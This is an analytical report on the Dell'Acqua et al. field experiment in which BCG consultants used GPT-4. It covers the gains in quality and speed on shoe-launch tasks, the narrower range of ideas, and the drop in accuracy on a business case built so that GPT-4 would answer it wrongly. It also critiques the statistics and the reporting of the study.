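# The jagged frontier experiment: management consultants working with GPT-4

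## What the experiment asked and how it was run

In spring 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, took part in a randomised experiment on how access to GPT-4, then the most capable AI language model available, affects professional work. Consultants with GPT-4 planned the launch of a new shoe faster and better than colleagues without it. But they were less likely than those colleagues to reach the right answer on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

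Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) first reported these results that September in a Harvard Business School working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The peer-reviewed version (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) appeared online in *Organization Science* on 11 March 2026 under almost the same title. In *March-April 2026 Issue of Organization Science* (2026), the Academy of Management announced it as the lead article. Some figures changed between the two versions. The average gain in quality on the shoe launch, for instance, went from more than 40% to about 32%, but the fall in accuracy on the business case stayed the same.

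### The model, the firm and the frontier

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes a reply to what the user types. Its developer, OpenAI, had opened ChatGPT, a chat service built on an earlier model, to the public in November 2022. Companies were therefore deciding what to do with such tools after only a few months' experience with them. They also had almost no rigorous field evidence, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). VentureBeat's *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT-4* dates the start of the researchers' work to January 2023, two months before OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4.

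Management consultants advise other companies on questions such as which product to launch or which part of the business to invest in. Much of the job is reading documents and figures, reaching a recommendation and writing it up so that a client will accept it. BCG hires about 1% of applicants and promotes mostly from within, based on strict performance appraisals. The participants were "individual contributors", the staff who do this work themselves. They were early in their careers, with up to four years of work experience on average, according to BCG's own account of the experiment. The academic researchers warn that more senior managers might have behaved differently.

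*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* uses the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary of the tasks an AI model is useful for. A task is inside the frontier if using the model improves people's results on it, and outside if using the model makes their results worse. The paper argues that tasks which look equally hard to a person, even two steps of the same consulting project, can fall on opposite sides.

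That definition differs a little from the one in the working paper, where Dell'Acqua and colleagues separated tasks that AI does easily from tasks beyond its current capability. The two definitions can classify the same task differently. If a model would fail at a task on its own, but its user notices the mistake and still benefits from the exchange, the task is beyond the model's ability but using the model does the user no harm. The rest of this report uses the later definition, under which a task's position depends on the people and how they use the tool as well as on the model. It also depends on the date, since a task that one model gets wrong may fall inside the frontier for its successor.

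Dell'Acqua and colleagues give three reasons why users can't simply learn where the boundary runs. First, language models have abilities that their developers did not deliberately build in, and these grow quickly, so experience with one version may mislead users about the next. Second, the models are directly useful to the people who work with them, in specialist fields as well as in everyday writing. Third, the models are opaque. Their wrong answers read as plausibly as their right ones, and it is hard to predict where they will fail. Their developers offered no guidance on how best to use them, so users relied on trial and error and on tips in online forums. They give the example that models of the time generated ideas easily, while some did poorly at basic arithmetic, which people would expect a machine to do well.

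This argument rests mostly on opacity. Usefulness alone does not hide the boundary, and the working paper first gave the same three features as reasons to expect AI to spread quickly through working life. Usefulness is probably connected to the boundary indirectly, because a worker who needs no technical skill to use a model can give it a task before anyone has checked how well it does that task.

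### Who took part, and how chance divided them

BCG's chief executive invited the firm's individual contributors by email to spend five hours on the study. Of the 852 people who completed an enrolment survey, 758 (89%) finished the experiment. They made up about 7% of BCG's consultants at that level. The survey covered gender, native language, education, office and time at the firm. It also included a personality test, self-ratings of creativity and a few questions about how well people knew fictional AI characters.

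The researchers used some of these answers for stratified random assignment. They grouped people by gender, location, time at BCG, openness to innovation and whether English was their first language, then divided each group at random. If consultants had chosen for themselves whether to use GPT-4, the keener or abler ones might have picked it, and the researchers could not have separated the tool's effect from the effect of those traits. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured, so a difference in results too large to be luck can be attributed to the tool.

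The researchers first randomly gave each consultant one of two assignments, and nobody did both. One group of 385 answered 18 questions about developing and launching a new shoe, from brainstorming to a press release. The other 373 advised the head of Kleding, a fictional clothing company, on which of its three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. Senior BCG staff who had once held the participants' jobs designed both assignments, and BCG uses some forms of these tasks to screen job applicants.

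Before this, everyone did an assessment task without AI. The shoe group wrote a plan for a new drink, and the brand group answered a question about Kleding's sales channels. This gave the researchers a baseline measure of each person's skill at such work. They could use it to check whether GPT-4 helped weaker consultants more than stronger ones, and to adjust for chance differences in skill between the groups.

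The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to one of three conditions. The control group worked without AI. The "GPT only" group had GPT-4, and the "GPT + overview" group had GPT-4 and a short training in how to write instructions for it.

| | Shoe tasks | Brand case |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 385 | 373 |
| Assessment task (no AI) | New drink, 30 minutes | Sales channels, up to 60 minutes |
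| Main task | 18 questions, 90 minutes | One memo of 500–750 words, up to 60 minutes |
| Control | 130 | 129 |
| GPT only | 129 | 119 |
| GPT + overview | 126 | 125 |
| Main measure | Average grade, 1 to 10 | Right brand recommended, yes or no |

Ninety-four people enrolled but did not finish. If consultants had dropped out because they disliked their assigned condition, the remaining groups would no longer have been alike, despite the randomisation. However, the final groups were close in size, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them in gender, native language, time at the firm, location or openness to technology.

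The experiment gives a sound estimate of GPT-4's effect on these 758 people in these tasks, but randomisation does not correct for who volunteered. About six in ten participants had described themselves as highly receptive to technology, and consultants who ignored the invitation may well have been warier of AI. Applying the estimate to all of BCG, let alone to other professions, therefore takes a further assumption.

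The split into two assignments also limits what the experiment can show. Chance also decided who got which assignment, so the two groups are comparable, and it is fair to say that GPT-4 helped with one assignment and hurt with the other. But the assignments differ in many ways at once (the materials, the time rules, the grading, whether a right answer exists), so comparing them cannot show which of those differences turned help into harm. The designers aimed to make the assignments comparably complex, but no participant could say whether they seemed equally difficult, because each saw only one.

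Accounts of this study confuse percentage points with percentages. In the brand case, 84.5% of the control group recommended the right brand, compared with about 65% of consultants with GPT-4 (both AI conditions combined). That is a gap of 19 percentage points, or a fall of about 23% relative to the control group. BCG's account uses the 23% figure. The working paper's abstract correctly gives the gap as 19 percentage points, but the abstract of the 2026 article has "19% less likely".

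### The tool, the clock and the rewards

Consultants in the two AI conditions used a chat platform that BCG had built on OpenAI's programming interface, rather than the public ChatGPT website. It worked much like ChatGPT but also logged every instruction a consultant typed and every reply the model gave, which later allowed the researchers to compare submitted answers with the model's text. Everyone had the same version, GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, with OpenAI's default settings, including the one for how randomly the model chooses words, so a difference between the shoe tasks and the brand case cannot come from a difference in the model.

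Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that 97.6% of those with access to GPT-4 used it at least once during the main task. The experiment compares people who could use GPT-4 with people who could not. If many people with access had not used it, this comparison would have understated its effect on those who did. Because nearly everyone used it, the effect of having access is almost the same as the effect of using it. The high uptake also means that the study provides little evidence about who would choose to use AI if left alone, as the authors acknowledge.

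On the shoe tasks, consultants had to stay for the full 90 minutes, because the researchers wanted to compare the quality of the work without some people rushing to leave early. They measured speed by noting when each person reached the eighteenth and last question, which was deliberately long and asked for the outline of a magazine-style article. On the brand case, consultants could hand in their memo at any time within the hour. Even the control group took only about 38 minutes on average, so there was usually time left to check an answer, and lack of time probably doesn't explain the mistakes.

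Consultants also had incentives to do the tasks well. Those who took part in earnest earned an "office contribution" recognition, which counted towards the annual bonus, and the best 20% were also mentioned to people with a say over their careers. The accounts of the experiment agree on these points but differ slightly on the rest. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote that the top 5% also received a small gift, and they mentioned no penalty. According to the 2026 article, the bottom 5% of performers forfeited their recognition. BCG mentions neither the gift nor the penalty, but adds that participation counted in the consultants' twice-yearly performance reviews.

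The accounts may all be true but incomplete. The discrepancy has little effect on the main comparisons, since none of the accounts describes different rewards for people with and without GPT-4. It matters more when the experiment is used, as it often is, to judge how careful people are with AI when something is at stake. A consultant who knows that poor work will cost part of a bonus has a stronger motive to check the model than one who can only miss out on an extra reward, and it is not entirely clear from the published record whether the participants knew of the penalty. They were not rewarded for speed. A senior BCG manager told the authors that as long as work arrives on time, the hours spent on it don't count in an appraisal. The authors therefore expect their results to apply best where quality within a deadline matters more than speed.

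### Registration, task selection and BCG's part

Before the experiment, the researchers filed a dated plan, called a preregistration, with the Open Science Framework, a public archive. The plan covered the design, the three conditions, the outcomes to be measured and the main methods of analysis. Preregistration helps prevent researchers from measuring many things in many ways and reporting only the results that came out well.

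The registration did not contain the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues state in a note to the 2026 article. It therefore supports the finding that GPT-4 raised or lowered particular scores, but not the theory used to interpret that finding. The researchers did plan the contrast between the tasks. They tried out both assignments beforehand and revised them several times until each fell on the intended side of the frontier. According to the working paper, they designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would make an error in the analysis. This is evidence against the suspicion that they invented the contrast afterwards to reconcile one good result with one bad one, though it doesn't show when they named it.

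The researchers picked the shoe tasks because GPT-4 did them well and the brand case because it did not, so the results cannot show how much of a consultant's work GPT-4 does well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was so capable that it was difficult to find a task on which skilled people would consistently beat it, which suggests, if anything, that such tasks were the less common kind. The brand case could still show how consultants would respond to a wrong answer. The researchers could make sure that the model's first answer would be wrong, but the pretests left open whether consultants, most of whom could solve the case unaided, would go along with it.

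BCG ran the experiment, collected the data and passed it to the research team for analysis. Three of the nine authors, Saran Rajendran, Lisa Krayer and François Candelon, worked at BCG at the time. *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post by their co-author Ethan Mollick on the blog One Useful Thing, credits them with running the study on the firm's side. A fourth author, Karim Lakhani of Harvard, was advising BCG on AI strategy. The working paper discloses this role but the 2026 article does not, perhaps only because the role had ended. The funding the authors acknowledge came from Harvard Business School.

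Accounts also differ on who designed the experiment. BCG says it designed the study with input from the academics. According to the article's contribution statement, Lakhani and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, also of Harvard, designed the experiment and led the analysis, while the BCG authors arranged access, made it possible to run the experiment and helped with some of the analyses.

This is common in research inside a company, and the study needed BCG to provide 758 consultants with bonuses at stake. But it means that an interested party gathered the data the academics used. The risk of bias is smaller when graders only have to check whether a memo names the right brand. BCG consultants did that scoring, and a separate round of grading by GPT-4 agreed with them in more than 97% of cases. Grades for creativity or persuasiveness depend far more on the grader's judgement, which is one reason it matters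 that the graders did not know who had used AI.

It is also hard to say which result BCG should have wanted. A firm that advises clients on AI can gain from evidence that GPT-4 makes professionals much better at their work, but also from evidence that it misleads people who use it for the wrong tasks, since companies pay for advice on avoiding that. The finding that reflects least well on BCG is that its consultants did worse with GPT-4 on a case most of them could solve without it. The paper has included this finding since its first version.

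## The shoe tasks, where GPT-4 improved the work

The 385 consultants with the shoe assignment imagined working for a footwear company where their boss wanted a new product to present at the next managers' meeting. They began by listing at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market or sport, then chose the best one and explained why. They described a prototype in a paragraph, laid out the steps to launch it and picked a name from at least four candidates. They then divided shoe buyers into segments, chose up to three, worked out what each would need and which mattered most, and wrote a slogan for each. Next they had to suggest ways to test the slogans, write a 500-word memo to the boss, plan a focus group, list competitors, write a memo to inspire employees, draft a press release and, finally, outline a long article about the whole process. An executive at a leading footwear company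 told the researchers that this was almost exactly how the firm developed its own shoes, except that it left out checking how a new shoe would fit with the existing range.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* sorts these questions into four types: creativity (listing ten ideas), analytical thinking (segmenting the market), writing (the press release), and persuasiveness (the memo telling employees why the shoe will beat its competitors). None of the questions has a single right answer or comes with documents or figures to interpret. GPT-4 could produce something usable from the wording of the question alone, so some improvement was likely. It was unclear how large the improvement would be and who would benefit most.

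Ten MBA students did the main grading, each with an assigned set of questions. Every answer received independent grades from three of them, on a scale of 1 to 10. They followed a short rubric for each type of question. On creative questions, for example, an answer that mostly built on existing ideas earned a 3 or 4, and a highly original one a 7 or 8. The researchers averaged the three grades for each answer, then averaged across questions to give each consultant one quality score. Blank answers counted only in a separate measure, completion, so running out of time did not lower a consultant's quality score.

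### More answers in less time

The control group answered 82% of the questions on average, compared with 91% in the GPT only group and 93% in the GPT + overview group. The paper's headline figure of "12.2% more tasks" is the average of the two AI groups' relative gains, 10.9% and 13.5%. These correspond to gains of 9.0 and 11.1 percentage points over the control average of 82.4%. Participants with AI answered about 16.6 questions on average, compared with 14.8 in the control group, a difference of fewer than two questions per person.

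The speed figure comes from the time each consultant took to reach the eighteenth question. The control group took 83.7 minutes on average. The GPT only group got there 23.1 minutes sooner (27.6% less time) and the GPT + overview group 18.8 minutes sooner (22.5% less). Averaging those two percentages gives the headline 25.1%. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance.

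The "25.1% faster" figure is the time saved on the first 17 questions. Someone who does the same work in a quarter less time gets through about a third more per hour. The true saving may be somewhat larger. The average covers all 385 consultants, but the control group left about three questions blank on average, so some of its members may never have reached the last one. If the researchers recorded the 90-minute limit as the time for those people, the control group's average time is too low. The speed and completion figures can't be added together as separate benefits, because people who work faster naturally leave fewer questions blank.

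### How much better the answers were

On the grades published in 2026, the control group averaged 4.37 out of 10, the GPT only group 5.68 and the GPT + overview group 5.86. The gains are 29.9% and 33.9% of the control average, and together they give the 32% that the article quotes. Scores within the control group were close together, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of only 0.45, so gains of 1.3 to 1.5 points put the AI groups' averages well above most control scores. The article's test statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant from the GPT only group would have a higher quality score than one from the control group about 93% of the time. For the GPT + overview group, the figure is about 98%.

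The gains were larger in the 2023 working paper, at 38% and 42.5%, which is where "more than 40%" came from. The working paper used two human grades per answer, and the 2026 article used three. The estimate fell because the control group's average rose from 4.10 to 4.37, while the AI groups' scores hardly changed (5.66 and 5.85 became 5.68 and 5.86). If the researchers kept the two original grades and added a third, that third grade must have averaged about 4.9 for the control group and 5.8 for the AI groups, a gain of about 18%.

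The researchers also had GPT-4 and hired design students mark the same work. They instructed GPT-4 to mark like a harsh but fair writing professor. The students studied product and industrial design and had experience designing footwear, and the article calls them design experts. Three of them marked the answers to all 18 questions, and nearly every answer received two grades. In a separate exercise, five of them rated the individual ideas from the first question for creativity. Each idea got ratings from four of the five, who did not see the list it came from.

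| Graders | What they graded | Control average | Gain, GPT only | Gain, GPT + overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people per answer (2023) | All 18 questions | 4.10 | 1.56 (38%) | 1.75 (42.5%) |
| Three MBA students per answer (2026) | All 18 questions | 4.37 | 1.31 (29.9%) | 1.48 (33.9%) |
| GPT-4 (2026) | All 18 questions | 7.10 | 1.22 (17.1%) | 1.35 (19.0%) |
| Design experts | All 18 questions | 4.50 | 1.61 (36%) | 1.75 (39%) |
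| Design experts | Single ideas, for creativity | 4.04 | 0.47 (11.7%) | 0.57 (14.0%) |

Consultants with GPT-4 scored higher in every set of grades, and in the working paper they did so on each of the 18 questions. The size of the gain is much less stable in percentages than in points. GPT-4's grades and the MBA students' grades give close estimates in points, but the percentage gain is about half as large with GPT-4's grades. This is mainly because GPT-4 gave the control group 7.1 instead of 4.4, and a similar gain is a smaller share of a larger number. Human graders also varied in strictness, with personal averages from 4.0 to 7.1. A scale that starts at 1 has no true zero, so an answer with a 6 can't be called 50% better than an answer with a 4. For whole answers, a gain of between 1.2 and 1.75 points out of 10 is a safer summary than 32% or 40%.

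The low figure for single ideas can't be explained this way, since the gain there is small in points too. The choice of graders probably doesn't explain it either, because design experts also gave the highest of the 2026 results when they marked whole answers. The difference must come largely from what they were grading. A whole answer can also earn marks for structure, detail and polish, which a single idea mostly lacks. That fits the view that GPT-4 helped consultants more with developing and presenting a product than with thinking of one. It isn't proof, because the single ideas came from one question while the other grades cover 18, and the researchers found significant gains for all four types of question.

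The graders might simply have been rewarding tidy text. Dell'Acqua and colleagues partly tested this by adjusting for the number of spelling and grammar errors, which left the gains virtually unchanged. They also argue that agreement between such different graders is evidence against the suspicion that AI-written text fools people. The agreement on direction is good evidence that the answers improved by the standards in the rubrics, but no grader could judge whether the shoes would have sold any better.

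### Whether weaker consultants gained more

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, consultants below the average performance threshold improved by 43% with GPT-4 and those above it by 17%, "compared to their own scores". The researchers split the GPT-4 users into halves by their results on the assessment task, a plan for a new drink, and compared each half's score on that task with its score on the shoe tasks.

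But a single result reflects luck as well as skill. A person may have a good idea, misread a question or get a strict grader. The half with the lowest scores will include a disproportionate number of unlucky people, who will tend to do better next time whatever happens in between. The top half will include more than its share of lucky people, who will tend to do worse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

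An extreme example shows how much luck can distort a comparison. Suppose all consultants are equally skilled and would average 5 over many tasks, but luck turns each single result into a 4 or a 6. On the drink task, the bottom half scores 4 and the top half scores 6. On the next task luck is random again, so both halves average 5, and the bottom half seems to have improved by 25% without any help. If a tool adds one point to everyone's work on that task, both halves average 6. The bottom half then appears to have gained 50% and the top half nothing, although the tool helped everyone equally.

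Real consultants differ in skill, so the distortion in the data will be smaller than this, but there are signs that it matters. In the 2026 analysis, consultants who scored a full point higher on the drink task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks, after adjustment for condition and background. Most of the initial gap between the halves therefore didn't carry over. Some of that may be because GPT-4 reduced real differences, since the estimate pools people with and without it, and some will be luck. The tasks also differed. The five drink questions closely match the first five shoe questions, but the shoe assignment had 13 more, which could have changed a person's average.

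The researchers could have settled much of this with the control group, whose members also did both tasks. They could have split that group into halves in the same way, measured how much each half changed without GPT-4, and subtracted those changes from the GPT-4 users' gains to find the effect of the tool. Neither version of the paper reports the control group's changes by half. The 2026 article drops the 43% and 17% from its text, but it keeps a graph of the GPT-4 users alone and still concludes that the weaker half gained most and that AI may be "a significant equalizer".

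BCG's report on the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), makes the even stronger claim that GPT-4 greatly reduced the spread in performance, so that people with low baseline scores nearly caught up with the best. It uses GPT-4's grades to compare the baseline with the main task, because different people might have graded the same consultant's two pieces of work. That avoids one source of noise. But the shoe-task scores are averages over 18 questions and the baseline scores are averages over only five, so luck affects the shoe-task scores less and they would bunch more closely even if nobody had used AI. The human grades for the shoe tasks show no sign of a narrower spread with GPT-4. Their standard deviation was 0.45 in the control group, 0.61 in the GPT only group and 0.52 in the GPT + overview group.

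It is fairly safe to say that both halves benefited. If the stronger half of the GPT only group had gained nothing, then even if everyone in the weaker half had beaten everyone in the control group, the GPT only group would have come out ahead in at most about 88% of random pairings. The actual figure was 93%. Which half gained more is still uncertain, and other research doesn't settle it, since results differ with the kind of work. The article cites *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which found that AI mainly helped the less skilled staff in customer support, and *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2024), which found that among small-business owners in Kenya, the stronger performers benefited from AI advice and the weaker ones tended to do worse.

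### How much of GPT-4's text the consultants kept

To measure how much of GPT-4's text survived in the submitted answers, the researchers used a score that they call retainment. It compares an answer with all the replies that the consultant received during the session and uses the most similar one:

retainment = 1 − (number of edits between the answer and the closest reply) ÷ (number of characters in the longer of the two)

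An edit means inserting, deleting or replacing one character, or swapping two neighbouring ones. The formula uses the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other. Suppose GPT-4 suggests the slogan "Shoes for wet floors", which has 20 characters including spaces, and the consultant submits "Shoes for icy floors". Changing "wet" to "icy" takes three replacements, so retainment is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. An exact copy scores 1. A consultant who combines parts of several replies gets a lower score than the amount of borrowed text would suggest, because the formula compares the submission with only one reply at a time.

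When retainment was averaged across each consultant's answers, the most common value was about 0.87. In an appendix to the working paper, the researchers describe this as essentially copying and pasting, but they warn against concluding that people had stopped thinking. A consultant might have spent several rounds instructing GPT-4 to improve its reply and then submitted the final version unchanged, which the formula does not distinguish from pasting in the first reply. Retainment was higher among consultants who had the training.

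Consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text also received higher grades. The best-fit line predicts a grade of 7.55 at a retainment of 0 and 1.21 points more at a retainment of 1. At the typical retainment of 0.87, it predicts about 8.6. The appendix does not name the graders, but these grades are far higher than those from the human graders, who gave GPT-4 users less than 6 on average. They fit GPT-4's own grades, which averaged about 8.5 for the same people. If the analysis used GPT-4's grades, the finding is partly circular, because GPT-4 gave the best grades to the answers most like its own writing.

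Candelon and colleagues report the same pattern in terms of rank. For every 10% by which a submission departed from GPT-4's draft, its author ranked about 17 percentile points lower in quality. That seems much worse than the 0.12-point drop in score that the fitted line implies for a similar change, but they could both be true if many consultants had nearly the same score, because a small drop would then move someone down many places. The BCG team says it relied mainly on human grades for analyses of this kind, which would make its result more convincing. The team concludes from this result that efforts to improve GPT-4's output made it worse. It advises companies to treat the output on such tasks as a plausible final draft, which they should check against the firm's rules and otherwise mostly leave alone.

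The data don't support that advice as firmly as BCG presents it, because consultants weren't randomly assigned to edit or copy GPT-4's replies. Those who got a poor reply had more reason to rewrite it, and their work may have scored low because of that reply. Consultants who were better at giving instructions may also have got replies that needed no changes. An experiment that gave everyone the same draft and told only some to revise it would separate these explanations. Even then, the result would apply only to questions that GPT-4 already answered well.

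### Better ideas, but more alike

A company that asks many people for ideas usually hopes for a wide range of them. To see how GPT-4 affected that range, the researchers split the lists from the first shoe question into single ideas and ran each through the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google program that converts text into a list of 512 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a computer can identify two descriptions of a boot for fishermen as similar even if they share few words.

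For each idea, the researchers calculated the average similarity to all the ideas from other people in the same condition, then averaged over the ten or so ideas on a consultant's list. A high score means the consultant had much the same ideas as the rest of the group. The researchers also put the question directly to ChatGPT in 100 separate sessions to see how varied its ideas were without a person involved.

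The control group's ideas were the most varied. Consultants with GPT-4 produced lists that graders rated as more creative but that resembled each other more, and the 100 sessions without any human input were the most repetitive. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants adopted the model's narrower range of ideas along with its higher average quality. This makes sense, since most of them kept much of the model's text. They all used the same model to answer the same question, and a language model tends to give similar replies to similar requests.

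BCG reports that ideas from GPT-4 users were 41% less diverse than those from the control group. The working paper's text gives no percentage. Candelon and colleagues add that editing GPT-4's output did not noticeably restore the variety. The two groups' ideas overlapped by less than 10%, so a company could widen its pool by collecting some ideas with AI and some without. In interviews, about 70% of a sample of participants said that heavy use of GPT-4 might weaken their own creativity over time, but a five-hour experiment could not test that.

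The narrowing does little harm to a firm that needs one decent proposal from each employee. Its effect is harder to judge for a firm that plans to develop only the best of several thousand ideas, because average similarity is a poor guide to the few outstanding ones. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the best ideas followed the same pattern as the lists as a whole.

The main text of the 2026 article omits the similarity and retainment analyses for the shoe tasks. It instead reports the design experts' grades, which are a better test of quality than the original paper offered. Readers of only the peer-reviewed version will therefore learn that GPT-4 users had more creative ideas, but not that their ideas were more alike or that most of them submitted GPT-4's text nearly unchanged.

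## The brand case, where GPT-4 made consultants less accurate

The 373 consultants with the brand case had to answer a single question: which brand should Kleding's chief executive, Harold Van Muylders, invest in to increase revenue, Kleding Man, Kleding Woman or Kleding Kids? Their memos had to defend the choice with figures or quotations and suggest ways to improve the brand. The instructions encouraged them to be creative about the improvements and to use their business judgement.

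The spreadsheet broke down the company's finances by brand, and the interviews came in a separate file. Consultants had already handled similar documents in the assessment task, where they had to decide whether the same chief executive should focus on company-owned shops, franchised shops or online sales. The goal in that task was profit growth, but in the brand case it was revenue growth, so the most profitable brand was not necessarily the right choice.

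### How the case misled GPT-4

The researchers adapted a business case of the type BCG uses in job interviews. They wanted consultants to do well on it and GPT-4 to get it wrong if a user simply pasted in the instructions and documents, so they made the spreadsheet look sufficient for the decision but put crucial details in the interview notes. According to the working paper, anyone who considered both the figures and the notes would reach a different conclusion from GPT-4's. The corresponding sentence in the 2026 article is garbled and seems to suggest that the full information led to the wrong answer, but the rest of the passage describes the same design.

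In an invented example of such a trap, the spreadsheet shows that one brand grew by 12% last year and another by 3%. In the interviews, one manager says that the first brand's growth came from a single large order that won't be repeated, and another complains that the second brand's shops kept running out of stock. The first brand looks like the better investment from the figures alone, but the second looks better once the interviews are considered. The details of the Kleding case may be quite different.

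Neither the working paper nor the main text of the 2026 article names the right brand, perhaps so that BCG can keep using such cases in hiring. An appendix to the working paper quotes a consultant who asked GPT-4 to draft a memo in favour of Kleding Man, as an example of someone who did the analysis without the model and used it for the writing. This hints that Kleding Man was the right answer, but the appendix draws on all 244 consultants who had GPT-4 and doesn't give this one's result.

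According to BCG, consultants using GPT-4 could still solve the case, either by relying on their own judgement or by prompting the model to think the problem through better. The model could also help with the persuasive part of the memo, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues say was inside the frontier, since only the choice of brand was outside it.

### How far accuracy fell

The published percentages and group sizes imply the following numbers of right and wrong answers.

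| | Control | GPT only | GPT + overview | Both AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 109 of 129 | 84 of 119 | 75 of 125 | 159 of 244 |
| Correctness | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| Gap from control, in percentage points | – | 13.9 | 24.5 | 19.3 |
| Fall relative to control | – | 16% | 29% | 23% |
| Recommended a wrong brand | 15.5% | 29.4% | 40.0% | 34.8% |

The last column contains both of the figures cited for this result, the gap of 19 percentage points and the relative fall of 23%. The 2026 article mixes up points and percentages in its body as well as its abstract, giving the two groups' losses in points as "24.5% versus 13.9%". The control group's figure appears as both 84.4% and 84.5% because 109 out of 129 is 84.496%.

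BCG's wording can also mislead. BCG writes that consultants with GPT-4 performed 40% better on the shoe tasks and 23% worse on the brand case, but the first figure is a rise in average grades and the second is a fall in the probability of being right. The two therefore can't be compared to find whether GPT-4 did more good than harm.

The combined gap is unlikely to be due to luck. Allowing for sampling error, the counts are compatible with a true gap of about 11 to 28 percentage points. The evidence for the GPT only group alone is weaker than the 2026 article suggests. In their summary of test results, Dell'Acqua and colleagues put the probability of a gap at least that large arising by luck at 0.002, but the counts in the table give about 0.008, and their own regression gives a similar figure. That is well below the conventional limit of 0.05 but above the stricter limit of about 0.004 that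 applies when researchers correct for all twelve comparisons in the summary. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say all their results pass the stricter limit. The gap between the two AI groups is even less certain, with a probability of about 0.08.

Skill and experience seem to have given limited protection. BCG reports that GPT-4 lowered performance by 17% even among the consultants with the best baseline results. In the academics' analysis, which pools people with and without AI, consultants who had answered the sales-channel question correctly were only about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the right brand. Those who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to choose it than longer-serving colleagues. That gap is nearly as large as the loss in the GPT only group, but the experiment did not randomize seniority, so other differences between newer and longer-serving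 staff could explain it.

### How many consultants GPT-4 led astray

A rough calculation, which is not in either version of the paper, turns these percentages into an estimate of how many people followed GPT-4 into error. Assume that the model's own answer was always wrong. Assume also that a share of consultants, r, adopted it whatever they would have concluded alone, and that everyone else did exactly as well as they would have done without it. Then only the people who did not follow the model could be right, and they were right as often as the control group:

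accuracy with GPT-4 = (1 − r) × accuracy without it

r = 1 − (accuracy with GPT-4 ÷ accuracy without it)

For the GPT only group, r is 1 − 0.706/0.845, or about 16%. For the GPT + overview group, it is 1 − 0.600/0.845, or about 29%. For both groups together, it is 23%, the same as the relative fall in accuracy. If the assumptions hold, 23 in every 100 consultants with GPT-4 adopted its answer. About 4 of them would have been wrong anyway, and the other 19 gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which matches the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

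The assumptions probably make r too low. If GPT-4 sometimes gave the right answer, more people must have followed it to produce the same loss. Write q for the share of right answers that a follower would get from the model. The estimate then becomes:

r = (accuracy without GPT-4 − accuracy with it) ÷ (accuracy without GPT-4 − q)

If q is 20%, for example, r rises to about 22% in the GPT only group and 38% in the GPT + overview group. The estimate is also a net figure. GPT-4 may have helped some consultants who would otherwise have chosen a wrong brand, and for each of them it must have misled one more consultant to produce the same totals.

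The consultants who would have been right without GPT-4 but were wrong with it can't outnumber all those who finished with a wrong answer. They make up between 14% and 29% of the GPT only group and between about 25% and 40% of the GPT + overview group. These ranges don't depend on how often GPT-4 was right, but they don't account for sampling error.

Most consultants with GPT-4 still recommended the right brand. BCG goes too far when it writes that even participants warned about GPT-4's wrong answers "did not challenge its output". Of the 125 people in the GPT + overview group, who received that warning, 75 chose the right brand, although the designers had made sure that the model's first answer would be wrong. Those 75 must have corrected the answer, ignored it or never asked for it. Only a minority relied too much on the model, but they were enough to more than double the rate of wrong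 recommendations. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, report that consultants' accuracy and the persuasiveness of their memos varied with how they used the model.

In informal conversations with BCG, many participants said they had found GPT-4's rationale for its recommendation very convincing, which helps explain why people followed it. BCG adds that the model produced the rationale after the recommendation and didn't derive the recommendation from it. If so, the reasons that persuaded participants may have had little to do with how GPT-4 reached its answer.

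### Faster work, but no more right answers

Consultants could hand in the brand memo early, so the time they took measures speed more directly than the measure used for the shoe tasks. The control group took 37.7 minutes on average. The GPT only group took 30.9 minutes, 18% less, and the GPT + overview group took 26.2 minutes, 30% less.

Part of the GPT only group's time saving was probably due to chance, because the group seems to have contained more people who worked quickly anyway. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted for background and for how long each person had spent on the assessment task, the saving fell from 6.8 minutes to 4.7 minutes, or about 12%. The same adjustment hardly changed the saving in the GPT + overview group.

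Speed and accuracy can be combined by asking what each group would produce in 100 hours at its average pace.

| In 100 hours of work | Control | GPT only | GPT + overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos with the right brand | 135 | 137 | 137 |
| Memos with a wrong brand | 25 | 57 | 92 |

The number of right memos is almost the same in all three groups because GPT-4 saved enough time to make up for the lower accuracy. The additional memos were nearly all wrong. A firm that could effortlessly recognise and discard wrong memos would therefore have lost nothing by giving its consultants GPT-4 for this case. In practice somebody has to find the errors, and little in the memos would help them do it.

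### Wrong memos that read better than right ones

The researchers checked which brand each memo recommended and also had people grade how clear, persuasive and well argued it was, from 1 to 10. One group of graders was made up of BCG consultants who had not taken part in the experiment, and the other of business students with grading experience. Both used a rubric based on how firms evaluate such work, and nobody told them the right answer. The coherence score is the average of the two grades.

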